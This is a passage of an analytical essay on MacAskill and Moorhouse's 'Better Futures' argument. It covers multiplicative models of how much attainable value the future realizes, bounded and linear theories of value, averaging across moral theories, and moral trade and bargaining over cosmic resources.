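Averaging the same five scores instead of multiplying them gives a result about eleven times as high, as the last row shows. MacAskill and Moorhouse support multiplication mainly with analogies. One is that wealth is distributed roughly as one would expect if many factors multiplied together. Another is that a life that is excellent except for severe depression or chronic pain may be closer to the median life than to the best ones.

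The second analogy seems fair, but it doesn't clearly support factors that can fall to zero, because many people in chronic pain have lives well worth living. If no single failure could destroy more than half of the value, the row with scores between 0.5 and 1 would be the better model. The average future would then realize 29% of attainable value, though mostly-great futures would still be rare.

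### Objections to the model

The argument gives no reason for using exactly five factors. One could count the treatment of digital beings as one factor, or count their welfare, their ownership and their votes as three. Increasing the number of factors from three to ten lowers the average from 14% of attainable value to 0.9%. With a hundred factors, the mean product is below 10⁻³⁰, which is hard to take seriously as a forecast.

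With that many factors, the 99.99th percentile no longer works as a measure of attainable value. At a hundred factors, it has shrunk almost as much as the mean, so the mean climbs back to about 10% of attainable value. Beyond roughly 120 factors, the mean exceeds 100%, because nearly all the expected value lies in futures rarer than one in ten thousand. OscarD raised this possibility in the discussion of the summary by MacAskill and finm, asking whether anything important happens in the best 0.01% of futures. In the five-factor version, those futures contribute only about 0.2% of the expected value.

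The researcher Carl Shulman made a different criticism in the same discussion. He argued that if value is extremely fragile, fixing one problem will still leave the future an extreme failure, because people will get many others wrong. Raising the future's value from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the optimum is a tenfold improvement but adds almost nothing. He concluded that far more is at stake in worlds where things tend to go right, for example because people reason and bargain better.

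MacAskill replied that this depends on the number of factors, and that Shulman's point holds for a hundred but perhaps not for five. Completely solving one of five problems doubles the mean product, from 0.031 to 0.0625. If society has already solved the other four, solving the last one raises the expected product from 0.5 to 1. This is a reasonable defense of working on such problems, but it gives no independent reason to think the number of factors is small.

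Another objection is that the model can't represent futures worse than extinction. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse says he and MacAskill left out such futures to keep the argument focused, not because such futures are very unlikely or not worth attention.

The omission could easily change the answer, because if the other futures average only 4.9%, a chance of slightly under 5% of a future worth −1 would bring the overall average to zero. MacAskill tentatively estimates that bad things such as suffering deserve about four to ten times the weight of good things such as happiness. On those weights, a future with as much suffering as the best feasible future has happiness would be worth −4 to −10, and a 0.5% to 1.2% chance of it would bring the average to zero. But MacAskill expects people to create bad things less often than they pass up chances to create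 good ones.

The assumption that the factors are independent is also doubtful. A society that thinks carefully about digital minds will probably think carefully about population size and wellbeing as well. Perfect correlation raises the mean from 1/32 to 1/6 without improving the average score on any factor, because high scores then occur together. MacAskill notes the uncomfortable implication that one decision-maker who might get everything right could be better than many who each get some things right. In the model, the single decision-maker would keep this advantage until their average score fell from 0.5 to about 0.36. He finds the argument intriguing but urges caution because centralized power has a terrible record.

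Finally, people may notice and correct their mistakes. If every factor gets a second try, as in the table, the average more than triples. Some mistakes would be easier to undo than others. A later generation could lift a ban on a valuable good, but the first wave of space settlement might claim nearly all the resources that will ever be available, and the first owners might be able to defend them indefinitely.

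The model leaves out deliberate efforts to bring about whatever is best, while MacAskill's estimate of 5% to 10% for F allows for them. The estimate is therefore close to the model's 5% only by coincidence, and the similarity doesn't support either number.

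## How much does the estimate depend on one's theory of value?

How much value is lost through a mistake, or left unachieved by a happy but modest future, depends on the theory of value one applies. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, MacAskill describes a common-sense utopia that never leaves the solar system and ends in about five billion years, after the Sun's red giant phase. Depending on the theory, the same future can realize anywhere from about 10⁻²² of attainable value to nearly all of it.

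Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* calls a theory of value "fussy" if it makes mostly-great futures very unlikely, say under 1%, given survival and no more deliberate effort to reach the best outcomes than people make today. The more likely a theory makes such futures, the more "easygoing" it is. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that most plausible theories are fussy.

### When value grows with resources

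On a linear view, such as the total view, twice the resources can produce twice the value. A civilization from Earth could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, which contain some 10²² stars. A perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the attainable value, and a utopia around a single star would achieve at most about 10⁻²² of it.

On a linear view, reaching a mostly-great future also depends on how the stars are used. Each parcel of resources contributes to the total independently, so some arrangement must yield the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. That arrangement might be the size of a planet, or a brief experience running on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If typical uses of a star are 1% as good as the best use, a civilization that uses every star in a typical way achieves 1% of the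 attainable value. To reach a mostly-great future, it would have to devote about half its stars to the best use.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a large gap between typical and best uses because many things people value have a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few cases far exceed the rest. Their examples include wealth, scientific citations and the cost-effectiveness of health programs. They also cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is thin evidence about what advanced minds could experience, but they add that uncertainty about the tail is enough to make the expected distribution fat-tailed.

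That last step better supports a claim about how much is at stake than a claim about what percentage of the best outcome a typical use achieves. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the best use is 1,000 times as good as a typical one, and a 90% chance that the two are equally good. In expectation, the best use is then about 100 times as good as a typical one. But a typical use still achieves about 90% of the best on average, because there is a 90% chance that it loses nothing.

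The main objection to linear views is that they favor gambles that seem unacceptable. In the debate that Tremlett hosted, MacAskill compares a certain solar-system utopia with a gamble that has a 10% chance of a utopia 20 times the size and a 90% chance of extinction. On a linear view the gamble is worth twice as much, but he finds it hard to accept that anyone should choose it. Linear views also imply that a large enough prize justifies a gamble however small the chance of winning, which philosophers call fanaticism.

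Avoiding fanaticism also has drawbacks. Forethought's *The Saturation View* describes an argument that reaches fanaticism by small steps. Giving up a certain good for a 99.9% chance of ten times as much seems sensible, and so does repeating the trade. After 50,000 trades, the prize is 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ times as large, but the chance of winning it is only about 2 in 10²². Anyone who rejects the final gamble has to refuse one of the trades. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that people who avoid fanaticism must also let their rankings depend on remote events they cannot affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt, and concludes that fanaticism is highly plausible by comparison. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, defends a more moderate view as the one common sense requires.

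### A ceiling on the value of the universe

One way to avoid fanaticism is to hold that value has a ceiling. As total value approaches the ceiling, additional resources add less and less. It seems most natural to apply the ceiling to the value of the whole universe, but surprisingly, this hardly raises the share of attainable value that the solar-system utopia realizes.

The reason is that the universe is probably vast, perhaps infinite, and probably contains many other civilizations, so humanity can change its total value only slightly. Over a small enough range, a smooth curve is nearly a straight line. Suppose the value of the universe is x/(x + 1,000,000), where x is the total amount of good in it. Suppose also that other civilizations already contribute a million units and humanity's best future would add one more. The universe's value then starts at 0.5, and humanity can raise it by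 at most about 0.00000025. A future that adds a hundredth of a unit achieves 1.0000005% of the possible gain, compared with 1% on a linear view.

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that something similar happens to a wide range of theories when there are enough people whom our choices don't affect. The average view is a simple case. Suppose N people exist elsewhere with average wellbeing a, and we add n people with average wellbeing w. The overall average changes by

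n(w − a)/(N + n),

which is very close to n(w − a)/N when N is much larger than n. The gain is therefore proportional to the number of people added, and each counts by how far their wellbeing exceeds a. This is a critical-level view, with the existing average as the critical level.

This argument assumes a crowded universe. In a nearly empty one, the curve would still bend within the range that humanity can affect, and the utopia could be worth much more. The value of our options therefore depends on distant beings we can never meet, which seems odd. Wilkinson's Egyptian example illustrates this objection, but the dependence is hard to avoid. *The Saturation View* notes that, given some standard technical assumptions, only critical-level theories, including the total view, make unaffected people irrelevant.

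### A ceiling on the difference humanity makes

One can rate the utopia as valuable by applying the ceiling only to the difference humanity makes, ignoring everything else in the universe. The result then depends heavily on how high the ceiling is. Suppose a future with x star systems of flourishing has the value x/(x + K), where K is the number of star systems needed to get halfway to the ceiling. The utopia (x = 1) achieves half the attainable value if K is 1, about 91% if K is 0.1, and about a millionth if K is a million.

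In the debate, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen points out that a ceiling on value can be high enough for the best futures to be many orders of magnitude better than today's world. MacAskill replies that people believe in a ceiling mainly because of common-sense intuitions, and those intuitions suggest a low one. He thinks the solar-system utopia would already put us more than halfway to the ceiling. Mogensen also argues that there is a ceiling, high or low, because the most natural extension of expected utility theory to gambles with infinitely many outcomes requires one.

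Lukas Gloor, another participant, defends the utopia because it gives existing people continuity and many of them have goals that don't require many resources. This defense doesn't rely on the shape of a curve. Gloor accepts that other considerations matter but doesn't want them to overwhelm how good this future would be for people alive now. Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, finds it strange that a trillion people could be wonderful while adding more would have no value. The independent researcher Michael St Jules worries that theories on which each extra being counts for less lead to egoism. If you were the only conscious being, your welfare would fall on the steep part of the curve, so even a small chance of this could outweigh everyone else's interests.

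*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) raises a more formal objection. It shows that caring about the difference one makes, combined with risk aversion, can violate stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value and a higher chance of reaching at least one.

For example, suppose the rest of the universe contains either 0 or 4 units of value, with equal probability. Option A adds 5 units in either case, so the total is 5 or 9. Option B adds 10 units if the rest of the universe contains 0 and 2 if it contains 4, so the total is 10 or 6. The principle ranks B higher because its worse total (6) beats A's worse total (5), and its better total (10) beats A's better total (9). But if we apply the curve x/(x + 1) to only the value humanity adds, A scores 0.83 and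 B averages 0.79, so the theory ranks A higher.

*Better difference-making views* proposes several repairs, one of which is to sort each option's possible outcomes from worst to best before comparing them. In the example, B then beats A by one unit at both ranks. However, under most of the repairs, the comparison between two options can depend on whether a third is available. They could also support risky bets even more strongly than ordinary expected value does, so someone who adopted a ceiling to avoid such bets might not want these repairs.

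### Adding goods and bads together or separately

Even with a low ceiling, the result depends on how the theory combines goods, such as happy lives, with bads, such as lives full of suffering. If the theory adds them jointly, it subtracts bads from goods before applying the curve, so the value of the future is v(g − b), where g is the amount of good, b is the amount of bad, and v is the curve that flattens out. If it adds them separately, it applies the curve to each first, so the value is v(g) + v(−b).

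Suppose one unit is a star system's worth of good or bad, with v(x) = x/(x + 1) for goods and the mirror image of that curve for bads. The solar-system utopia, with one unit of good and nothing bad, is worth 0.5. Now consider a civilization that uses all 10²² stars well except for one part in 10²². Its goods are worth almost 1, the maximum, but its bads add up to one star system and subtract 0.5. The total is just under half the attainable value, so the future isn't mostly-great. One part in 10²² of today's global wealth, about $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent.

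The table applies these assumptions to several futures. In the last column, the value of goods is still capped, but the disvalue of bads grows in proportion to their amount. The figures are new calculations based on the curves above.

| Future | Linear | Ceiling, joint | Ceiling, separate | Ceiling on goods only, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One star system, no bads | 10⁻²² | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
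| All stars, no bads | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All stars, one part in 10²² bad | about 1 | about 1 | just under 0.5 | about 0 |
| All stars, 1% bad | 0.98 | about 1 | about 0 | about −10²⁰ |
| All stars, 49% bad | 0.02 | about 1 | about 0 | about −5 × 10²¹ |

In the column for joint addition, even a future that is 49% bad comes close to the ceiling, which may be too lenient. MacAskill and Moorhouse's main objection to joint addition is what they call "scale-tipping". Imagine millions of galaxies of suffering exactly balanced by millions of galaxies of happiness, so that the whole is as good as extinction. Adding one happy star system raises its value from 0 to 0.5. It is hard to believe that such a tiny change could make a future no better than extinction half as good as the best one.

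In the discussion of MacAskill and finm's summary, OscarD proposes a theory that avoids this problem by multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population size that levels off. One more star system would barely change the average, and so would barely change the value. MacAskill identifies this as a version of a theory by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. He agrees that it avoids scale-tipping, but notes that the ceiling must still apply only to the difference humanity makes. The theory may not be easygoing either, because once the population is large enough, value is proportional to average wellbeing, which has no ceiling. If engineered minds could have a hundred times the wellbeing of happy humans, the utopia would be worth at most about 1%.

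OscarD also thinks that adding goods and bads separately is implausible, partly because it's unclear what unit to add. If the unit is a whole life, a life with a great deal of joy and some pain counts as good and adds nothing to the bads, but if the unit is a moment, all its painful moments count as bads. Since one part in 10²² can halve the value of the future, the choice of unit could almost entirely determine the estimate.

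The argument that separate addition is fussy also assumes a civilization that spreads to all the stars. Suppose, with the same curves, that 1% of whatever a civilization does is bad. Its value peaks at 0.82 when it occupies about ten star systems, and stays above 0.5 from just over one system to nearly a hundred. Further growth adds almost nothing to the goods but keeps adding to the bads. If no society could get the bads below 1%, the best feasible future might be a civilization this small, and a utopia confined to the solar system, also with 1% bads, would be worth about 60% as much. So the theory could be fairly easygoing about small futures, even though it is fussy about vast ones. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse think widespread settlement is likely if humanity survives.

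Very bad futures are a problem for both ways of adding. If there is no limit on how bad things can get, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of an excellent one, so extinction may look preferable, though it might not if aliens would later settle our part of the universe and do worse. If there is a limit, adding vastly more suffering to a world already near it barely lowers that world's value.

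MacAskill and Moorhouse infer that easygoing theories are unlikely to be correct because they make up only a small share of the possible theories. This seems weak evidence by itself, since the share depends on how one divides up the possible theories. The objections to each theory are stronger evidence, but linear views face serious objections too. In the debate, MacAskill called the whole subject a mess and said he had no positive view he was excited about.

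### A ceiling on each kind of experience

A year later, in *The Saturation View*, MacAskill offered a bounded theory based on work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. It starts from the intuition that a universe filled with copies of the single best life would be missing something. It represents all possible types of experience as a map. Each good experience lights up a small region of the map, and further experiences of the same type add less and less brightness. The value of a world is the total brightness from its good experiences minus the total from its bad ones.

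A toy version of the theory has a map of nine cells, each of which can contribute at most 1. One kind of experience, however often it is repeated, adds value in at most six cells, so a uniform world can't exceed 6, while a varied world can approach 9. In the full theory, each experience adds value in a far smaller part of the map. MacAskill suggests that getting close to the maximum might take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience.

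This theory has a ceiling, but it does not seem easygoing. The solar-system utopia contains the experiences of only a hundred billion people at a time, so it would probably leave most kinds of valuable experience unrealized. The one part in 10²² argument doesn't apply here, because it depends on a single star system getting halfway to the ceiling. But a future could lose most of the attainable value through lack of variety, even if everyone in it were happy.

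The theory also weakens the argument that a ceiling on the whole universe's value makes value linear. If aliens' experiences are very different from ours, they don't affect how much value ours add. In an infinite universe, though, other civilizations may already have had every kind of experience, and MacAskill admits that we may well live in such a universe.

He thinks the strongest argument against the theory is how it treats negative value. Because repeated suffering also adds less and less badness, the theory implies that in some situations, creating any given amount of suffering along with one barely happy life is better than doing nothing. He calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and argues that any theory that limits badness and ranks gambles by expected value has a similar problem.

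Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to the project itself because MacAskill fits the map to moral intuitions rather than to independent facts about the world. The essay compares this to a style of thinking that the philosopher Karl Popper spent much of his career attacking. MacAskill is open about his approach and thinks the theory should be judged by its implications. That seems a fair way to test a theory of value, but it makes the theory a poor basis for a precise figure because he can adjust the size of the map.

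### Averaging across theories

Someone who is unsure which theory is right might want to average them. *No Easy Eutopia* illustrates this with three utilitarian theories, each given a one-in-three chance of being correct. The utopia's value of 0.0001 on the unbounded theory stands in for a very small number.

| Future | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
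| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The utopia's average value is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.53. On this calculation it is mostly-great.

But the calculation assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three theories. Nothing guarantees this, because each theory fixes only the ratios between its own differences in value. We can therefore multiply all the numbers in a theory's column by the same positive number without changing the theory, but doing so changes how much that theory counts in the average.

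MacAskill and Moorhouse show the effect with two options. The safe one has a 90% chance of the utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious one has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future. The next table gives the average value of each option under five ways of putting the theories on a common scale. These averages are new calculations based on the essay's numbers, and they can be compared only within a row.

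| What counts equally on every theory | Safe option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| The gap between the worst future and extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| The gap between the worst and best futures | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| The spread (standard deviation) of the four futures | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Whatever each pair of theories treats in the same way | 167 | 1,667 |

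In the first row, the ambitious option is far worse than extinction, because a 10% chance of −10,000 outweighs everything else. In the other rows, the ambitious option is the better choice.

The last row gives the worst future the same value on the unbounded theory and the theory bounded only above, which makes sense because both count suffering in proportion to its amount. This means multiplying the unbounded column by 10,000. The columns for the two bounded theories can stay as they are, because those theories treat goods in the same way. The best future is then worth 10,000 on the unbounded theory and 1 on the others, so the chance of reaching it largely determines the average.

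MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the first three methods for depending on the size of the reachable universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that it was over a billion times larger than they had thought. If the gap between extinction and the best future is held fixed, this discovery would have cut the unbounded theory's weight by a factor of a billion in decisions about anything of a known size. It would be absurd for a theory in which scale matters to lose influence because more is at stake. They find equalizing the spread more plausible, and report that the safe option then comes out slightly ahead. The table gives the opposite result because it counts each of the four futures once, so this method also depends on which outcomes one includes.

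Under both of the methods they consider most plausible, the step from extinction to the best future matters more on the unbounded theory than on the bounded ones. They tentatively conclude that a fair way of handling uncertainty is itself fussy. But they mention a counterargument. Someone who held the unbounded theory but knew nothing about the physical world would most want influence in universes where far more value is possible than in ours, perhaps an infinite amount. A fair division might then give that theory little influence in our universe.

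Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to an easygoing theory, on which the future after survival is worth 0.8 on average. If the other theories give a value of zero or more, averaging across theories by credence puts F at 16% or higher, well above MacAskill's 5% to 10%. To defend a lower figure, this person would have to give easygoing theories less credence, expect the actual future to fall well short of the utopia, or use a scale on which those theories count for less.

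### Suffering-focused and person-affecting views

Theories that focus on suffering fit the scale badly. Under strict negative utilitarianism, only suffering counts. If humanity's extinction left no suffering behind, no future could be better than extinction, so 0 and 1 on the scale would coincide and no percentage could be calculated. If animals or aliens would go on suffering without us, a future in which humans relieved that suffering could be better than extinction. A small, quiet civilization that did so might then be close to the best feasible future.

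Other views give some suffering a special status without ignoring happiness. The philosopher Calvin Baker describes a position on which enough hellish lives are worse than any number of barely bad ones. A scale with a limit can represent this, because the combined badness of the barely bad lives might never reach that of the hellish ones. It would be harder to represent the stronger claim that even one hellish life is worse than any number of barely bad ones. If even a tiny risk of the hellish life were worse than the certainty of the barely bad ones, no probability would make the two equally bad, and the gamble method would give no number.

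St Jules holds an asymmetric person-affecting view, on which creating miserable beings makes the world worse but creating happy ones doesn't make it better for their sake. On this view, leaving most of the 10²² stars empty loses no value, because nobody is worse off. The utopia could therefore be close to the best feasible future. St Jules still prioritizes improving the future over preventing extinction, because an enormous number of descendants could have lives that go badly.

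Mogensen argues that adding happy people is not neutral, using an example he thinks he owes to the philosopher Teruji Thomas. The numbers are the wellbeing of four possible people, and a dash means the person never exists.

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | – | – | 3 |
| B | 5 | – | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | – | 9 |
| D | 5 | −2 | 6 | – | 9 |

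B and C have the same number of people at the same welfare levels, so they seem equally good. C and D have the same people and the same total welfare, so a utilitarian would rank them equally. (Mogensen writes that D has the higher total, but a tie is enough for the argument.) B and D are then equally good. But D only adds a happy person to A, so if such additions are neutral, D isn't better than A, and neither is B. That seems absurd, since B replaces a miserable life with two good ones.

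St Jules finds the example compelling, but he takes it as evidence against a single ranking of outcomes, not against the asymmetry. He would let the ranking depend on which options are available. Mogensen answers that outcomes can come about without anyone choosing them, so there may be no set of options for the ranking to depend on. Gloor goes further and doubts that there is one correct approach to possible people, whose interests he considers underdefined. MacAskill says in *Better Futures* that a reader who rejects objective moral facts can replace "the correct view" with the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. This helps only if those preferences include a stable ranking of futures. If the ranking changes with the options, the same future could be worth 0.9 given one set of options and 0.3 given another.

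### Human-centred views and views that welcome AI successors

Moorhouse contrasts people who want the future to keep recognizably human values with people who expect a great future to be radically different, perhaps with other kinds of beings in charge. He cites Dan Faggella's idea of a "worthy successor" as an example of the second view. Both groups want to avoid an obvious AI catastrophe, but they may disagree profoundly about what should follow.

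Two observers who expect the same events can disagree about whether humanity survives. Forethought's definition of extinction makes an exception for a morally valuable successor, so whether a world of AIs counts as extinction depends on the value of those AIs. Suppose there is a 70% chance of a future run by humans and worth 0.3, and a 30% chance of one run by AIs. An observer who thinks the AI future has no value would put the probability of survival (S) at 70% and the expected value given survival (F) at 0.3. An observer who thinks it is worth 0.9 would put S at 100% and F at 0.48.

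Part of this dispute is about a factual question, whether AIs would be conscious. In the debate, Greg Colbourn, a donor and advocate for a moratorium on advanced AI, says that AI successors probably wouldn't matter morally. Tremlett, who wrote the debate's question, intended a world with non-conscious AIs and no humans to count as extinction. Evidence that AIs were conscious might persuade some people with this concern to value an AI future more highly, but it wouldn't persuade someone who values human life and culture for their own sake.

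Moral theories that value variety give another reason to value successors. A future limited to human kinds of experience would miss any regions of MacAskill's map of experiences that only other minds could reach. The best future might then contain both humans and very different beings. *No Easy Eutopia* lists mistakes in both directions: a society could preserve the values of the early 21st century and miss a great deal of moral progress, or its values could drift away from human ones until they were worthless.

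On some environmental views, neither kind of expansion has value. If the ideal is to leave most of the cosmos as a permanent nature reserve, the solar-system utopia might be close to the best feasible future because it leaves the other stars alone.

### Views that rank only some futures

A person might think that neither a human-centred future nor a successor's future is better than the other, without thinking that they are equally good. MacAskill and Moorhouse exclude such incomplete rankings from their analysis, though they call the exclusion a very substantive assumption and suggest further work on it. They also cite the philosopher Erik Carlson's result that some incomplete rankings still allow measurement.

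When a ranking is incomplete, the gamble method can sometimes give a range. Someone might be sure that the solar-system utopia is better than a 20% chance of the best feasible future with extinction otherwise, and worse than a 70% chance, but have no ranking in between. The utopia's value would then range from 0.2 to 0.7, and more careful thought wouldn't necessarily narrow the range. If every future had a range this wide, F would too, and estimates of 25% and 60% could both fit the same moral view and the same forecast.

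## What would a future settled by agreement or bargaining be worth?

People could reach a narrow target by coming to agree on what is best and then building it. If they don't agree, those who hold the correct view could still bargain with everyone else. Forethought considers bargaining the more promising route.

### The case for expecting agreement

Agreement leads to a mostly-great future only if most people with power reach the same moral view, the view is correct, and it motivates them to act. Optimists can point to some progress over the last few centuries, as much of the world has abolished slavery, extended civil rights and adopted democracy. Most governments that aren't democratic now claim to be. Many remaining disputes also depend on facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences.

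Advanced AI could settle many of those factual questions and point out mistakes in people's reasoning. It would probably also become better at ethics than any human. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that each person could run billions of simulations of their own reflection, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years.

Wealth might help too, because the value people get from spending more on themselves falls faster than the value they get from helping others. Suppose spending x dollars on yourself is worth √x to you, and each dollar spent on others is worth 1/2,000. The next dollar spent on yourself is worth 1/(2√x), which falls below 1/2,000 once x passes a million. You would keep the first million dollars and give away the rest. If you had a billion dollars, you would give away 99.9% of it, even though you care only slightly about others.

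### Why agreement may not come

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that past moral progress is weak evidence for the agreement we would need. Our values come from the same history we are judging, so that history naturally seems to us to lead in the right direction. Some of the agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after a long campaign by the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Forethought also cites Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev's *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), which found that Western countries and the rest of the world grew further apart over 40 years on subjects such as divorce and homosexuality. MacAskill and Moorhouse have not vetted that study.

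On some views, there has also been serious moral regress. If the US fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, the country would now have over a billion people, which a total utilitarian might count as an enormous gain. Much of the progress that did occur came from groups that organized and protested on their own behalf, which is impossible for chickens and for people who will exist only if we create them.

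People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so views that are close now could end up far apart. Two people who set off from the same spot in directions one degree apart are 17 centimeters apart after ten meters and nearly three kilometers apart after 160 kilometers. Forethought models reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time, so reflecting a hundred times as long makes that distance ten times as large. This assumes that good arguments don't pull people toward the same views, which an optimist would dispute.

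Better advice doesn't help people who don't want it. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to put it into practice. Or suppose you are about to buy your partner a birthday present, and you suspect that after many years of ethical reflection you would want to spend the money on strangers. Most people would still buy the present. An argument that would persuade you after a million years of thought may also fail to persuade you in an afternoon.

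The argument from wealth has a similar gap, since selfish wants can also be linear in resources. Someone might want as many copies of themselves, or as many galaxies, as possible. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. But they reinvest most of their income, so the 6% figure is weaker evidence of selfishness than it seems. Forethought estimates that giving makes up perhaps 20% to 50% of their spending.

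Agreement looks doubtful whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, people who reason well are more likely to believe the same things, but the truth may seem alien to them, and they may avoid learning it or fail to act on it. If there are no such facts, people have nothing outside their own preferences to converge on. Even two utilitarians who care only about pleasure would need to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Some readers of drafts replied that after reflection they would want other people to get whatever those people want. Forethought doubts this prediction, comparing it to a six-year-old's confidence that a classmate will be a best friend forever.

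Ideal reasoners might still act alike even if their intuitions differed. Each would know that the others were equally rational and well informed, so each might treat their own intuition as one data point among billions and defer to the pooled opinion. This argument seems good if moral questions have answers and people's errors are mostly independent. If the errors have a common source, such as human evolution, the pooled opinion will contain them too. Someone who thinks ethics is about their own considered preferences has little reason to defer. The group would also first have to agree on whose opinions to count, including whether to poll AIs.

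In the discussion of Forethought's summary, OscarD suggested a slower route, in which a minority that looks for the truth could pull everyone else along over many generations, because most people follow the morality of their society. Moorhouse answered that bad ideas may spread better than good ones, even among excellent reasoners. OscarD replied that a steady effort by some people would still help if an idea's truth didn't affect how well it spread, but might fail if true ideas spread worse than false ones, for example because the truth is very complicated.

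We also can't rely on people to realize most of the future's attainable value by pursuing their own interests. Self-interest has made the world rich because trade enriches both sides. But creating more happy people may benefit nobody who already exists, and creating digital servants with poor lives may benefit their owners. The result could be much better than today's world and still realize only a small part of the attainable value.

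### Trade between moral views

If most people never adopt the correct view, those who do can still get some of what they want by offering the others something in return. Suppose Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it. This kind of moral trade requires only that the parties care about different things to different degrees.

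The potential gains from bargaining are much larger in space. Suppose 99.9% of people hold a common-sense view on which a utopia in the Milky Way achieves most of what matters, and 0.1% are total utilitarians. If everyone kept an equal share of the roughly 20 billion galaxies within reach, the utilitarians would get 0.1% of them. But the majority has little use for distant galaxies, so the utilitarians can offer their share of the Milky Way, or resources that are available sooner, in return for the majority's share of the other galaxies. The majority then gets its utopia, and the utilitarians get every galaxy except the Milky Way. The result is close to the best possible by each group's standards.

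Even groups that want the same place can gain from compromise if each cares more about some parts of it than others. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them even if most habitats disappear. The two sides race to control the first general AI, and the winner will impose its values everywhere. Each side has an equal chance of an outcome worth 100 to it or one worth 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

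They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as many of the insects. They would keep some of every species and perhaps add lifelike robots or simulated wildlife that can't suffer. This might be worth about 60 to both the ecologists and the welfarists. Each side would then get 60 for certain instead of an expected 50.

Tomasik notes that the terms of such a deal depend on power. A side that would win the race nine times out of ten has no reason to accept half. Being correct therefore gives a view no advantage in bargaining, and a small group with the right values gets little unless the others can satisfy it without giving up much.

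People also miss many possible moral trades. In 2008, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that charities on opposite sides of the gun control debate give the part of their spending that cancels out to a cause both support. Five years later, Tomasik had not heard of any organization doing this. He suspects that each side overrates its own effectiveness, and that donors partly want to show which side they are on. Offering money for something people hold sacred can even make them less willing to compromise. AI could make it easier to negotiate and enforce contracts, but it wouldn't necessarily remove these other obstacles.

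### When both sides want everything

Trade achieves much less if both sides have linear views and want the same resources for different purposes. Suppose one group wants to turn all matter into one kind of structure, another group wants a different kind, and neither sees any value in the other's. If they split the matter evenly, each gets what an even contest would have given it on average, so the only gain is avoiding the losses from fighting. Compromise did better in Tomasik's example because each side could give up what it cared about least, which isn't possible here because each side values every unit of matter equally.

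Some groups would prefer a gamble to an even split. Suppose the value of a mind grows with the square of its size. Half of all matter M would then be worth M²/4, while a 50% chance of getting all of it would be worth M²/2 on average.

Groups with linear views can still gain if one arrangement suits both of them. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might build a society whose members have plenty of both. However, Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) points out that two groups with equal resources can at most double the value each gets. If each controls one galaxy, and they find a way to use both galaxies that is almost ideal on both views, each gets almost two galaxies' worth of value instead of one. A hundredfold gain would require a use that is nearly ideal on a hundred different views, which seems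 very unlikely.

Views that look similar may be the hardest to combine. If Annie and Bob both think worship is what matters but worship different gods, nothing they do can serve both views. Either of them could probably make a better deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

### How much would altruists control?

On a linear view, the value of the future therefore depends heavily on how much the view's supporters control. As a rough rule, Forethought suggests that if 1 person in N is altruistic when the bargaining happens, altruists make up about 10 in N of the people with approximately linear preferences. If 1 person in 1,000 is altruistic, for example, altruists make up about 1% of that group.

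In a simple example, 1,000 people have equal resources and one of them is altruistic. About 900 are easily satisfied, and they trade away their distant galaxies for what they want near home. The other 100, including the altruist, want as much as they can get. If these 100 divide the galaxies equally, the altruist gets 1%. Without further gains from trade, the future then achieves about 1% of its attainable value if the correct view is linear, the altruist holds it, and nobody else's use of the galaxies has any value.

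If the other 999 people were all easily satisfied, the altruist could end up with nearly everything. The altruist's share depends on how many people have linear preferences, as the table shows. Only the 10% row uses Forethought's rule; the others are new calculations with the same setup.

| Share of people with linear preferences | Altruists' share of the contested resources, if 1 person in 1,000 is altruistic |
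|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% (only the altruists) | Nearly 100% |

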